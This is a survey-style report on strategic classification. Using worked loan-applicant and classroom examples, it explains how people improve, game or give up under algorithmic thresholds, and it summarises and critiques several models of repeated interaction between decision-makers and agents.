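# Long-run dynamics between algorithmic decision-makers and the people they judge: improvement, manipulation and exit

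## How people respond when an algorithm decides about them

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can change what the decider sees. For example, a bank may use an algorithm to score loan applications, an employer to filter CVs, or a university to rank applicants. The algorithm bases its decision on observable facts about a person, which gives the person a reason to change those facts. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) gives everyday examples: people open extra credit accounts before they apply for a loan, retake standardised tests, or switch schools to raise their class rank. Some of this effort improves the qualities the decider cares about, and some only makes the person look better. Other people see the requirements and give up.

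Much of the theory starts from a single encounter, with one rule and one response to it. Real lenders and employers face the same population year after year, and both sides adjust. Most models of the long run extend the single-encounter game, so that game has to be explained first.

### One loan applicant, four responses

Ana, an invented applicant, wants a loan. The bank wants to know her ability to repay, which is her *qualification*, but cannot observe it directly. It instead observes a *feature*, in this case her credit score. In this example, both run from 0 to 100, and both start at 50 for Ana. People whose qualification is 60 or above repay their loans, and people below 60 default. The bank's algorithm accepts anyone whose score reaches a *threshold*. The bank is the *decision-maker*, and Ana is an *agent*, the usual word for a person who responds to a rule in her own interest.

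Ana can pay down her debts and build up savings, which raises both her ability to repay and her score. This is *improvement*. She can instead pay a stranger with a spotless record to list her on their credit card account, a practice known as tradeline renting, which raises her score without changing her ability to repay. This is *manipulation*, or gaming. She can also change nothing and accept the decision, which is *inaction*.

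The remaining response is *exit*, in which the person does not apply. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) lists opting out among the ways people react once they understand how a system judges them. Exit can do harm well beyond the decision. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) recounts a case from the writer Virginia Eubanks in which a child welfare risk score counted a family's past use of public services such as food stamps. Eubanks argued that this gives families a reason to avoid those services.

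In a one-off game where applying is free, exit and inaction have the same result for someone the bank would reject anyway, so the simplest models leave exit out. The results differ when applying isn't free, or when the bank learns about the population from the people who apply.

### The game played once

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the model that most later work builds on. The decision-maker first publishes a rule, aiming for verdicts that match people's original qualifications. The agent reads the rule, changes her feature if acceptance is worth the effort or expense, and then receives the verdict. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player publicly commits to a strategy and the other picks the best response to it. The decision-maker can therefore work out the agent's response in advance and choose the rule accordingly.

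Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that finds that pupils' success correlates with the number of books in their parents' home. If the school starts to admit children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. This illustrates *Goodhart's law*, a principle from financial policy which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a goal. Hardt and colleagues do not think keeping the rule secret is a lasting solution, since outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions and the law sometimes requires disclosure.

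Suppose a loan is worth b = 10 to Ana, where b is the *benefit of acceptance*. Raising her score by one point costs her c_M = 0.5 through manipulation or c_I = 0.8 through improvement. The bank sets its threshold at 60, the level at which people actually repay, so Ana is 10 points short.

- Improvement costs 8 and leaves her with a net gain of 2.
- Manipulation costs 5 and leaves her with a net gain of 5.
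- Inaction and exit leave her with 0.

She manipulates her score. She would have chosen to improve if manipulation had been impossible, but manipulation gives her a larger net benefit. The bank then lends to someone who will default, a *false acceptance*. Everyone with a score between 40 and 60 makes the same choice, because faking more than b/c_M = 20 points is not worthwhile for anyone.

A bank that foresees this can correct for it by raising the threshold by those 20 points, to 80. Applicants whose true ability is 60 or more can still reach the threshold at a cost of 10 or less (someone at exactly 60 just breaks even). Nobody below 60 can reach it without spending more than the loan is worth, so the bank's decisions are correct again. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that when each state has a fixed cost, regardless of where the person started, the decision-maker can learn a nearly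 optimal rule from a modest number of examples. For arbitrary costs, the problem becomes computationally intractable.

They also tested the method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were wrong and the amount of gaming was small. The researchers assigned a cost to each of 15 features and calculated what a spammer would do, rather than observing real spammers adapt. The result therefore concerns the method's robustness and provides little evidence about how people behave.

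The higher threshold also makes qualified people work harder to be accepted. An applicant with a true ability of 70, whom the bank would once have accepted as she was, now has to put in 5 units of effort to raise her score to 80. The *social cost* of the rule is the effort that already qualified people make only to be recognised as qualified. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, make the same point with a cut-off of 50, where people whom the decision-maker could otherwise have identified correctly have to put in extra effort because others might cheat.

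The higher threshold doesn't make Ana improve either. She is now 30 points short, improvement would cost 24, and she does nothing. In fact no threshold can make her improve, because closing a gap of g points costs 0.8g by improving and only 0.5g by gaming. The bank can decide how many people move, but it can't influence whether they improve or game. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) describes this as the basic obstacle in the one-round literature: agents cross the boundary in the cheapest way, so where gaming is cheaper the decision-maker cannot induce improvement without outside help such as a subsidy. In Ana's case the subsidy for improvement would have to cover more than 0.3 per point.

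The outlook is better if a higher score always brings some real ability with it. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that a person who moves to a higher score becomes as likely to succeed as the people who already had that score. With a single feature, the most accurate threshold then lies between the naive one and the gaming-proof one (between 60 and 80 in Ana's world). The assumption is plausible for coursework or professional training but fails for unread books, and people usually disagree about which of these a given feature resembles.

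### Which effort a scoring rule can reward

The argument that people will always fake a feature when faking takes less effort than improving depends on there being only one feature to fake. Kleinberg and Raghavan model a case with several features. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among activities, each of which raises one or more features at a known rate. The decision-maker sees only the features and turns them into a score. The agent tries to get the highest score possible, so the decision-maker has to choose a scoring rule that encourages her to spend her effort on the activities the decision-maker prefers.

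Their example is a class with a test and homework. A unit of cheating adds 3 to the test, a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework, and a unit of studying adds 2 to each. On either piece of work alone, dishonesty raises the mark more than studying does. The teacher can still get the student to study, because matching one unit of studying takes two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying, or one and a third units in all. Suppose for simplicity that marks rise in proportion to effort, and that the test counts for a share w of the grade. Each unit of studying then adds 2 to the grade whatever w is, while cheating adds 3w and copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying raises the grade most when w is between one-third and two-thirds, so a teacher who puts 90% of the grade on the test encourages cheating instead.

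If cheating and copying were easier still, at 5 per unit, four-fifths of a unit of dishonest effort would achieve as much as one unit of studying, and no weighting would induce students to study. More generally, whether a scoring rule can induce an activity depends on the smallest total effort that yields at least as much of every feature as one unit of that activity. If that effort is below one unit, no sensible rule can induce the activity, because the agent can always switch to the easier alternative and have effort left over. Otherwise, some rule can induce it, and a weighted sum of the features is enough. A sensible rule here is one under which better features never lower the score and there is always some feature worth raising further.

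Ana's problem is the special case with one feature. A unit of effort adds 1.25 points if spent on improvement and 2 if spent on manipulation, so 0.625 units of faking replace one unit of improvement, and the bank cannot use that feature to encourage improvement. It may be able to if it finds more features that real financial health raises together but that people have to fake one at a time. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest this approach for restaurants on a review site. An owner can buy reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both the ratings and the number of visitors, so a ranking that balances the two strengthens the incentive to cook well.

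A decision-maker who wants to encourage several kinds of effort at once may be unable to, even when each could be encouraged alone. Suppose that studying history adds 3 to the history exam, studying physics adds 3 to the physics exam, and coaching in exam technique adds 2 to both. A teacher who cares about only one subject can induce students to study it, since matching one unit of study takes one and a half units of coaching. A teacher who wants students to study both subjects cannot induce this, because one unit of each kind of study adds 3 to both scores for two units of effort, while coaching adds the same for one and a half. Kleinberg and Raghavan use conflicts like this to prove that finding the best achievable mix of efforts is computationally hard in general.

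This result applies to loans only to a limited extent, because it covers scores, where a little more is always worth having. Under an accept/reject rule, someone over the threshold gains nothing from further effort, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave that case open. They also assume that all agents face the same conversion rates and that the decision-maker knows those rates. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) studies accept/reject rules, with more general costs and with agents who may not fully understand the rule or how one feature affects another. These agents put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability and then stop.

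### When either route can fail

So far Ana has known exactly what her money would buy. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, drop that assumption. In their model, each route has a flat price and delivers a boost of uncertain size. Improvement costs more, but its boosts tend to be larger. An agent weighs the price of each route against the chance that it takes her over the threshold.

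Suppose the loan is still worth 10 to Ana, improvement costs 3 and manipulation costs 2, which is the ratio Alhanouti and Naghizadeh use in their simulations. If improvement is certain to work from her starting point, it is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Manipulation that works half the time is worth 5 − 2 = 3, and its chance of success would have to exceed 90% for it to be the better choice. In general, improvement is better when b(p_I − p_M) is larger than C_I − C_M, where b is the value of the loan, p_I and p_M are the chances of acceptance by each route, and C_I and C_M are the fixed costs. Manipulation can therefore cost less and still be the worse choice, even in a single round with a single feature.

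Ana's chances depend on how far she is below the threshold. For someone just under it, nearly any boost is enough, so manipulation is almost as likely to succeed as improvement and is easier. For someone further down, a small boost is not enough. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find three patterns of response among people below the threshold, depending on how hard it is to improve.

| Cost of improvement | Responses, from the lowest scores up to the threshold |
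|---|---|
| Low | inaction, then improvement, then manipulation |
| Moderate | inaction, then manipulation, then improvement, then manipulation |
| High | inaction, then manipulation |

In all three cases, the people closest to acceptance risk manipulation. The middle row looks odd because people far from the threshold will not pay for improvement when it may also fail, but will still risk manipulation because it costs less.

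Here the threshold does influence which route people take, because the bands in the table move with it. Someone 5 points short may manipulate. If the threshold rises by 15 points, she is 20 short, which is too far for most fakes but perhaps not for real improvement. Under conditions on how scores and boosts are distributed, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that a lender who anticipates these responses sets a higher threshold than one who does not. Fewer unqualified people then get in by manipulation, and where improvement is not too burdensome, more people get in by improving. The lender raises the threshold purely for profit. Some of the burden again falls on qualified people, since more of them have to manipulate to get in.

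Lower thresholds have the opposite effect, which matters for policies meant to help disadvantaged groups. In simulations built on real credit-score statistics, a lender that ignored strategic behaviour lowered the threshold for African American applicants to equalise acceptance rates. This pushed some of them from improvement towards manipulation, and fewer ended up qualified than when acceptance rates were unequal. A lender that anticipated the response needed only a modest change to the threshold and preserved most of the incentive to improve.

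These simulations probably overstate the appeal of improvement. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh gathered reported gains of 45 to 85 credit-score points for honest methods, such as loans designed to build a credit record, and 7 to 45 points for tricks such as tradeline renting. Some of the figures come from companies in the credit-building business. The simulation treats these gains as boosts of 0.45 to 0.85 and 0.07 to 0.45 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. But a FICO score runs from 300 to 850, so a gain of 85 points should be a boost of about 0.15. With the inflated boosts, improvement is the best choice for unqualified people from about 0.12 to 0.71 below the threshold, which is nearly all of them. The model also assumes that anyone who tries to improve becomes qualified, even if their score does not rise enough for acceptance. The reasoning about the surer route still holds, but these problems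 cast doubt on the size of the effect.

### What changes when the two sides meet again

Suppose Ana will need another loan next year. If she rented a stranger's record, the arrangement lapses and she is back at 50. If she learned to budget, she keeps some of that skill. The share of a qualification that survives to the next period without new effort is its *retention*, γ, and the weight Ana gives to next year relative to this one is her *patience*, β. Huang and colleagues show that together these make improvement more worthwhile. They also include a *leg-up*, δ, the gain in ability that acceptance itself can bring. Their example is a student who scores well on one exam and may then get more of the teacher's attention and learn more. An unqualified person who is accepted through manipulation may therefore become qualified afterward, which cannot happen in the one-round game.

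The bank adapts too. It retrains its algorithm on last year's applicants, some of whom were faking, and the new rule changes what this year's applicants do. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and borrowers as two populations that keep adapting to each other. In one version of the model, their behavior cycles indefinitely.

Repetition has a narrower meaning in the standard "online" version of the problem that Podimata describes. The decision-maker announces a new rule every round and tries to keep its total errors close to those of the best fixed rule. The agent who responds considers only the current round, and her qualification does not change, so the model can't be used to study whether effort brings benefits later. Podimata also points out that most models assume agents fully know the rule, which people seldom do. Repeated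 contact is one way they might learn it.

People can also respond by leaving. A rejected applicant who never returns drops out of the bank's records, and if enough people like her leave, the bank learns from an increasingly unrepresentative group.

### Better off than under what?

Hardt and colleagues remark that early work on adversarial learning treated the game as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss. They think this is a poor fit because both sides often want the same outcome. For example, a good student and a good college are both pleased when the college admits the student. From here on, this report calls an arrangement *positive-sum* when both the decision-maker and the agents do better than they would under a stated alternative. The alternative must be stated because changing it can change whether the arrangement counts as positive-sum.

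For example, suppose Ana's bank has three applicants, with true abilities of 50, 70 and 90. The bank earns 4 when an applicant repays a loan and loses 10 when one defaults. As before, a loan is worth 10 to each applicant and faking costs 0.5 a point.

| Net gain of | No lending | Threshold 60 | Threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant at 50 (Ana) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Applicant at 70 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
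| Applicant at 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All three applicants | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| Bank | 0 | −2 | 8 |

Compared with no lending, the threshold of 80 gains the bank 8 and the applicants 15 between them, and it leaves nobody worse off. Compared with the threshold of 60, it transfers 10 from the applicants to the bank. The right comparison depends on what would have happened otherwise. A bank that loses money at 60 will not keep that threshold for long, which favors the comparison with no lending. But a bank with enough reliable customers to absorb a few defaults might keep it, and then the applicant at 70 has a fair complaint.

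The totals also don't show who gains. Ana gets nothing from the threshold of 80 under either comparison. Whether she loses by it depends on the harm a default would do to her, D, which the table leaves out. If D is greater than 5, the loan she could have obtained by faking at the lower threshold would have left her worse off than a rejection.

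## Students and borrowers whose effort lasts but pays off late

Improvement tends to last longer than manipulation, so being judged repeatedly can give Ana a reason to improve. But improvement also tends to be slow, and a person who must wait for the reward may decide it isn't worth the effort. Two models treat these effects separately. In the first, a student's knowledge helps her immediately and continues to help her later. In the second, a borrower's effort also has lasting effects, but she gains nothing until she has improved enough to reach the threshold.

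### A course with more than one test

*Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example to T rounds with the same student. Before the course begins, the teacher announces how much the test and the homework will count in each round. The student has one unit of effort per round and wants the highest total grade over all rounds. The teacher wants him to put as much effort as possible into the activities she values.

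Some of the student's effort carries over. For each activity, what he brings into round t is

s_t = s_0 + Ω(e_1 + … + e_{t−1}),

where s_0 is what he started with, e_i is the effort he made in round i, and Ω is the share that carries over. His scores in round t depend on s_t + e_t. An hour of study therefore counts in full in the round when he does it, and at the rate Ω in every later round. For cheating, Ω is zero.

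In Harris and colleagues' example, a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test score, a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and a unit of studying adds 1 to each. In a single round, no weighting of the two scores can get the student to study, because two-thirds of a unit of dishonest effort, split evenly between cheating and copying, raises both scores as much as a whole unit of studying. If knowledge carries over in full (Ω = 1) and each score makes up half the grade, a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5 to this round's grade and nothing to later ones, while a unit of studying adds 1 to this round's grade and 1 to every later one.

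| Plan for three rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat every time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Study every time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Study twice, then cheat | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The student does best by studying in the first two rounds and cheating in the third. He always cheats in the last round because, as in the one-round game, no later grade depends on what he learns. He therefore spends no effort on studying in a one-round course, at most half of it in a two-round course and at most two-thirds in a three-round course. Harris and colleagues state their result for three rounds or more, but with these numbers two rounds are enough to get him to study in the first.

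The explanation extends the single-round test of whether an easier mix of activities could produce the same scores. Over several rounds, the easier mix has to match the scores in every round. To match one unit of studying in the first of two rounds, the student would need two-thirds of a unit of dishonest effort now and another two-thirds later, or one and a third in all. Each extra round increases the dishonest effort needed but not the studying. Harris and colleagues prove that whenever no easier mix can match the scores in every round, a weighted sum of the scores in each round is enough to induce the plan.

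Extra rounds also give the teacher more freedom in how she grades. With two rounds left, the test has to count for between one-third and two-thirds of the current grade, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example. With four rounds left, studying adds 4 to the student's total and cheating adds at most 3, so he does better by studying under any weighting.

### What the teacher has to know and promise

Harris and colleagues assume that both sides know how effort turns into scores, how much of it carries over and how many rounds there will be. The teacher also has to commit to the whole sequence of grading rules in advance. The student studies in the first round to raise his later grades. If he suspects that she will cancel the later tests, or switch to material where his knowledge doesn't help, studying is worth only 1 to him and he cheats.

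The course must be longer when less knowledge carries over. If Ω is 0.1, studying adds 1 now and 0.1 in each later round, so it takes more than five later rounds to beat the 1.5 from cheating. Harris and colleagues conclude that a long enough course will make the student study if he retains any knowledge.

That conclusion generously assumes that what carries over never fades any further and that the student cares as much about the last grade as about the first. Huang and colleagues point out that the model omits both depreciation and discounting. If the student instead retains a fraction γ of his knowledge from one grade to the next, and values each grade β times as much as the one before, studying is worth 1 + βγ + (βγ)² + …, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − βγ). If βγ is below one-third, this limit is less than 1.5 and no course is long enough. A teacher who overestimates these numbers may get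 only gaming, as happened in Huang and colleagues' simulations of a ladder of tests when the designer overestimated retention by 10%.

The benefits of cheating must also fade faster than those of learning. This is reasonable for copied homework, but a forged diploma works at every later application. If 80% of the benefit of cheating carried over in the classroom example, cheating would add 1.2 to each later grade while studying would add 1, and a longer course would increase the advantage of cheating. More rounds help only when the activity the teacher wants raises later scores more than the alternatives do.

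The fixed budget of effort matters too, because it makes studying displace cheating. The student has one unit of effort in each round and no reason to save it, so he uses all of it, and every hour he studies is an hour in which he doesn't cheat. Harris and colleagues also work out a version in which he can make as much effort as he likes, but each activity becomes harder the more he does of it. In the three-round course he then studies 3 units in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. He also puts 1.5 units into cheating and 1.5 into copying in every round, however long the course is. In this version, a longer course adds studying but doesn't reduce cheating or copying, so Harris and colleagues' view that the change leaves their findings generally unaltered is fair only for studying. Real students probably fall somewhere between the two versions, since their time is limited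 but seldom fully used.

Harris and colleagues also offer an algorithm for finding the best sequence of grading rules, but it relies on the false claim that if a teacher can get students to follow either of two plans, she can also get them to follow the average of the two. In the earlier example, the teacher could get students to study either history or physics, but not half of each. The algorithm may therefore fail when activities compete in this way. The argument about extra rounds doesn't depend on the algorithm.

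### Improvement that arrives gradually

*Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (Xie, Tan and Zhang, 2024) considers effort that takes time to show, unlike an hour of study in the classroom, which raises the next grade. One of its examples is a woman who wants to become more creditworthy and puts great effort into finding a well-paid job. She then has to work for months before she has the savings and payment record that a lender looks for.

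Suppose Ana is in this position. Xie and colleagues describe her by a profile q_t, a list of her strengths at time t, scaled so that its overall length is always 1. The bank has an ideal profile d in mind, also of length 1. The similarity between the two, x_t, is 1 if Ana matches the ideal perfectly and 0 if she has nothing in common with it. The bank accepts her once x_t reaches the threshold θ. Ana makes a single effort k, between 0 and 1, at the start. In each period her profile then becomes

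q_{t+1} = q_t + k · x_t · d, rescaled to length 1.

The pull toward the ideal grows with a person's effort and with how close she already is to it. Xie and colleagues justify the effect of closeness by saying that better-qualified people have more resources and make better use of what they learn.

The result is easier to follow in terms of a gap, G = √(1/x² − 1), which is zero for a perfect match and grows without limit as the similarity approaches zero. Each period divides Ana's gap by 1 + k. If she starts with a gap of G_0 and the threshold corresponds to a gap of G_θ, the number of periods she has to wait is

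H = ln(G_0/G_θ) / ln(1 + k).

Any effort above zero would eventually bring her as close to the ideal as she likes, so the only question is whether the wait is worth it. Xie and colleagues set the benefit of acceptance, b, at 1 and let it lose value with each period of waiting. In terms of patience β, which equals 1/(1 + r) for their discount rate r, her utility is

U = β^H − k.

More effort shortens the wait but costs more. Xie and colleagues prove that a worthwhile level of effort exists only when

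ln(G_0/G_θ) · ln(1/β) < 0.316.

The first factor measures how far Ana has to go, and the second measures how impatient she is. The limit of 0.316 comes from a numerical solution.

Suppose Ana starts at a similarity of 0.5, the threshold is 0.9 and β is 0.83. The product is 0.23, so effort is worthwhile. Her best choice is k = 0.32, which gets her the loan after about 4.6 periods. By then the loan is worth 0.43 to her, and she gains 0.11 overall. A modest change in the circumstances would make her give up.

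| Threshold θ | Patience β | Lowest starting point from which effort pays | Ana, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.34 | makes an effort |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.78 | does nothing |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.53 | does nothing |

A very high threshold discourages a borrower because her progress slows as she nears a perfect match. For a given effort, halving a small gap takes as long as halving a large one, so the wait for a loan grows without limit as the threshold approaches a perfect match. If she starts further away, she must halve the gap more times, and even the greatest possible effort halves it only once per period. If she is impatient, she values the later loan less, but the effort comes at the start and is just as burdensome.

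Applicants' best level of effort rises the further they start from the threshold, levels off at about 0.32 and then drops straight to zero. Near that drop, two applicants with almost the same record can therefore behave quite differently, and a small rise in the threshold can lead someone who would have worked hard to improve to make no effort at all.

This gives a decision-maker who wants people to improve a reason not to set the threshold too high. A higher threshold requires more improvement from those who try, but fewer people try. Xie and colleagues find that the threshold producing the most total improvement falls as people become less patient. If starting points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, for example, the best threshold is about 0.84 when β is 0.83, and about 0.78 when β is 0.77. A bank would choose its threshold this way only if it valued improvement for its own sake. A bank that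 cares only about repayment might prefer a high threshold, however many people it discourages.

The equation for Ana's progress has little evidence behind it. Xie and colleagues took it from an earlier model of how recommendations shift people's tastes, and argue that people improve in a similar way when they imitate a role model. The exact limit of 0.316 holds only if they are right about this and about the form of the discounting. But the general pattern should appear whenever people put in effort early, benefit later and progress more slowly the further away they start.

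### Faking at the speed of an honest learner

Xie and colleagues then let Ana manipulate the similarity that the bank sees, x_t. An overnight jump would give her away, because the bank knows how fast an honest person can improve. The most she can safely do is imitate someone who makes the greatest possible effort, k = 1, and halve the apparent gap in each period. Even then the bank catches her with probability P at some point during the application, and never accepts her if it does. Xie and colleagues set the cost of manipulation equal to the distance she has to fake, θ − x_0, where x_0 is her starting similarity. Her utility is then

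(1 − P) · β^(H_1) − (θ − x_0),

where H_1 is the wait with k = 1.

In the case where Ana was willing to improve, with a threshold of 0.9 and β at 0.83, faking takes more effort than honest improvement (0.4 compared with 0.32). But it gets her the loan after 1.8 periods instead of 4.6, and if the bank never catches anyone, she gains 0.32 by faking and only 0.11 by improving. Faking is attractive here because it is faster, whereas in the classroom dishonesty was attractive because it took less effort.

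Once the probability of detection, P, exceeds about 0.28, Ana improves instead of faking. If she is more impatient, with β at 0.77, she doesn't improve at any P. She fakes when P is below about 0.35 and does nothing when it is above that. Stricter checks stop her from getting a loan by faking, but they don't give her a reason to improve. For that, the bank would have to shorten the wait or lower the threshold.

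Xie and colleagues prove more generally that, when the threshold is high enough, who manipulates depends on the risk of detection. With no risk, everyone above a certain starting point manipulates. With a moderate risk, only people in a middle range of starting points do, and above a critical level of risk nobody does. For three combinations of threshold and patience, they computed the range of starting points from which people manipulate.

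| Threshold θ | Patience β | P = 0 | P = 0.1 | P = 0.2 | P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.91 | 0.364–0.995 | 0.435–0.994 | 0.513–0.993 | 0.796–0.966 |
| 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.499–0.976 | 0.613–0.973 | 0.740–0.958 | nobody |
| 0.953 | 0.99 | 0.773–0.953 | nobody | nobody | nobody |

A 10% chance of detection is enough to stop very patient people from cheating when they face the lowest of these thresholds. In the least patient group, which faces the highest threshold, some people still cheat even at 50%. The rows differ in both threshold and patience, so the table can't separate their effects, but Xie and colleagues also find that the chance of detection needed to stop cheating rises with impatience.

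In this model, any risk of detection is enough to keep people just below the threshold honest, whereas in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model they were the most likely to risk manipulation. They need very little effort to qualify, so cheating would risk the whole loan to save almost no effort. This assumes that the bank is as likely to catch a tiny lie as a large one, provided the liar never moves faster than an honest learner. If small lies were much harder to spot, these people would probably be tempted to cheat.

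### When the effort wears off

So far, a single effort has kept Ana moving toward the ideal forever. Xie and colleagues relax this by letting her old habits pull her back. In each period her profile now moves toward a mixture of the ideal and her starting profile:

q_{t+1} = q_t + x_t · (k · d + (1 − k) · q_0), rescaled to length 1.

With k = 1 she forgets nothing. With less effort, waiting is no longer enough for her to cross the threshold. She ends up between her starting point and the ideal, and the less effort she makes, the closer she stays to her starting point.

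This reverses Ana's decision in the case where she was willing to improve. The effort of 0.32 that would have got her the loan now raises her similarity from 0.5 to about 0.75, where it levels off. She would need an effort of more than 0.56 to reach 0.9. With β = 0.83, she no longer finds the loan worth that much effort and the wait, so she does nothing.

A very patient person might still make the effort. With β at 0.99, for example, Ana could choose an effort of 0.65, qualify after five periods and have a net gain of about 0.3. This contradicts Xie and colleagues' further claim that nobody who forgets will choose an effort above 0.35. That limit rests on a proof with a sign error, but the possibility that people stall short of the threshold does not depend on it.

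Xie and colleagues also consider a milder case, in which Ana never slips back but her original effort weakens over time, to half its initial strength in the second period, a third in the next and so on. She still approaches the ideal eventually, but with an effort of 0.32 she would need roughly 40 periods to reach the threshold instead of fewer than five. The loan would be worth almost nothing to her by then, so slowing improvement can discourage an impatient person as much as improvement that stops.

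### Exam scores, credit scores and the evidence on delay

Xie and colleagues applied the model to two sets of scores, which they used as people's starting similarities. One is a synthetic dataset of 1,000 students with marks in mathematics, reading and writing. The other is the distribution of FICO credit scores for four racial groups in the United States. They fitted a smooth curve to each group's scores, then calculated the threshold that would produce the most improvement and the share of people who would manipulate under it.

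Greater impatience lowered both the best threshold and the total improvement for male and female students and for all four groups of borrowers. Manipulation became rarer as the chance of detection rose, and disappeared when detection was likely enough. These patterns mostly confirm that the mathematics works as expected, since only the starting points came from data and the model generated everything people did next. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of manipulation and the probability of detection are unknown and hard to estimate.

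In the fitted curves, starting points on the scale from 0 to 1 average about 0.53 for white borrowers and 0.19 for African American borrowers. With a threshold of 0.9 and β at 0.83, effort is worthwhile only for people who start above 0.34. About 30% of white borrowers and 82% of African American borrowers fall below that point on the same curves. A single threshold could therefore discourage most African American borrowers from making the effort, even if they were as patient and capable as everyone else.

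Experiments in schools provide better evidence that delay matters. Levitt, List and colleagues (2016), in *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, offered students rewards for their performance on low-stakes tests, and scores rose substantially when students received the rewards immediately. An earlier version of the study, by List, Sadoff and colleagues (2013), reports that the incentives had no motivating effect when the rewards were delayed. These experiments concern effort on a test, which is a much smaller commitment than months of study or saving. They still suggest that the steady discounting in Ana's utility may overvalue late rewards. List and colleagues interpret their result as hyperbolic discounting, in which the first bit of delay reduces a reward's value disproportionately. Xie and colleagues expect their qualitative results to hold under that kind of discounting, but the range of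 people who give up could be considerably wider.

### A lasting benefit against a late one

Effort has lasting effects in both models, but a long horizon encourages the student and discourages Ana, the borrower. The student benefits from his knowledge in every round, starting with the current one, so each extra round gives him more reason to study. Ana is rewarded only once, when she reaches the threshold, and the reward shrinks with each extra period she has to wait.

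The classroom example can show how the two effects trade off. Its numbers stay the same and knowledge still never fades, but the student now has Ana's patience of 0.83, and studying raises his grades only after a delay. In a three-round course, he still studies in the first round if the benefit starts one round later, but only just, because the two later grades are worth 1.53 to him and cheating now is worth 1.5. If the benefit starts two rounds later, he cheats. In a ten-round course, he studies despite a delay of up to four rounds, because enough graded rounds remain after it. Even if the course never ended, he would not study for a benefit that was eight rounds away.

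A decision-maker can therefore encourage honest effort by letting people use a skill more often or by rewarding it sooner. Xie and colleagues suggest several ways to reward it sooner: a company can offer internships before permanent jobs, a university can promise rejected applicants a transfer if they meet certain conditions, and a teacher can replace part of a final exam with quizzes. A series of tests with a promotion after each can do both, since people get an early reward and need the same skill again at the next level.

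## A ladder of tests: when honest effort beats cheaper cheating

A borrower who handles a starter credit card well can move on to a larger loan and eventually to a mortgage. Huang and colleagues model this kind of progression as a ladder in which each level has a higher threshold and a larger reward than the last. They find that even when faking a point is easier than earning one, a designer can often get people to climb honestly without paying subsidies or trying to catch cheats, provided that people keep enough of what they learn between rounds and the thresholds are spaced correctly.

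### How the ladder works

Suppose Ana's bank offers several levels of credit, numbered from 1 at the bottom. In each round she decides how many points to improve by, at c_I each, and how many to fake, at c_M each. Her feature is her qualification at the start of the round plus both kinds of points. If it reaches the threshold for the next level, she moves up one level. If it falls below the threshold for her current level, she moves down one. Otherwise she stays where she is.

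The level she ends up on then pays her for the round. Level 1 pays nothing and every level above it adds b, so level l pays b(l − 1). Her qualification also changes before the next round:

q_{t+1} = γ · (q_t + e_t) + δ · (l − 1).

Here q_t is her qualification at the start of round t, e_t is the improvement she makes in that round, and l is the level she has just reached. She keeps a share γ of her qualification and gains a leg-up of δ for each level above the lowest. For example, if γ is 0.8 and δ is 0.2, and she improves to a qualification of 2 and reaches level 3, she keeps 1.6, gains 0.4 and starts the next round at 2. Faked points don't appear in the formula, so if she relied on them she has to fake them again.

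Ana plans over an unlimited number of rounds, with patience β.

### What an honest point costs once it lasts

Suppose Ana needs one more point to pass this round's test. Faking it costs c_M and leaves her nothing for later. Improving by a point costs c_I, but she still has γ of that point next round. Each point she brings into the next round is worth at most c_I to her then, since she could always buy it at that price. The part she keeps is therefore worth at most βγc_I today, and the net cost of the honest point is at least

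(1 − βγ) · c_I.

If this exceeds c_M, Ana does better by faking in every round and on every level, so she never improves. Changing the thresholds or the rewards can't help, because neither affects the comparison. The leg-up doesn't affect it either, since she gets the same one however she reached the level. Huang and colleagues show that the condition for honest effort is easier to meet if promotion helps people more the better qualified they already are.

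With β and γ both at 0.8, the net cost of a point of improvement is 0.36 times c_I. If improvement costs 0.8 a point and faking costs 0.7, the net cost of improvement is 0.288, below the cost of faking, so a ladder can induce improvement. If improvement costs 1.5 and faking costs 0.4, the net cost of improvement is 0.54, and no ladder can induce it. Ana always faked in the one-round game, where improvement cost her 0.8 and faking 0.5. With the same costs in a repeated game, improvement becomes possible once βγ exceeds 0.375.

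The condition only tells the designer when to give up. Where it allows improvement, Ana's choice still depends on the thresholds.

### One threshold, round after round

The simplest ladder has two levels and one threshold, which Ana must meet in every round to hold the upper level. Huang and colleagues find three threshold ranges, each with different behavior. The table gives examples calculated from their formulas, with β = γ = 0.8, costs of 0.8 and 0.7, a reward of b = 1 per round and no leg-up.

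| Threshold | Does nothing | Fakes | Improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | nobody | nobody | everyone below 3 |
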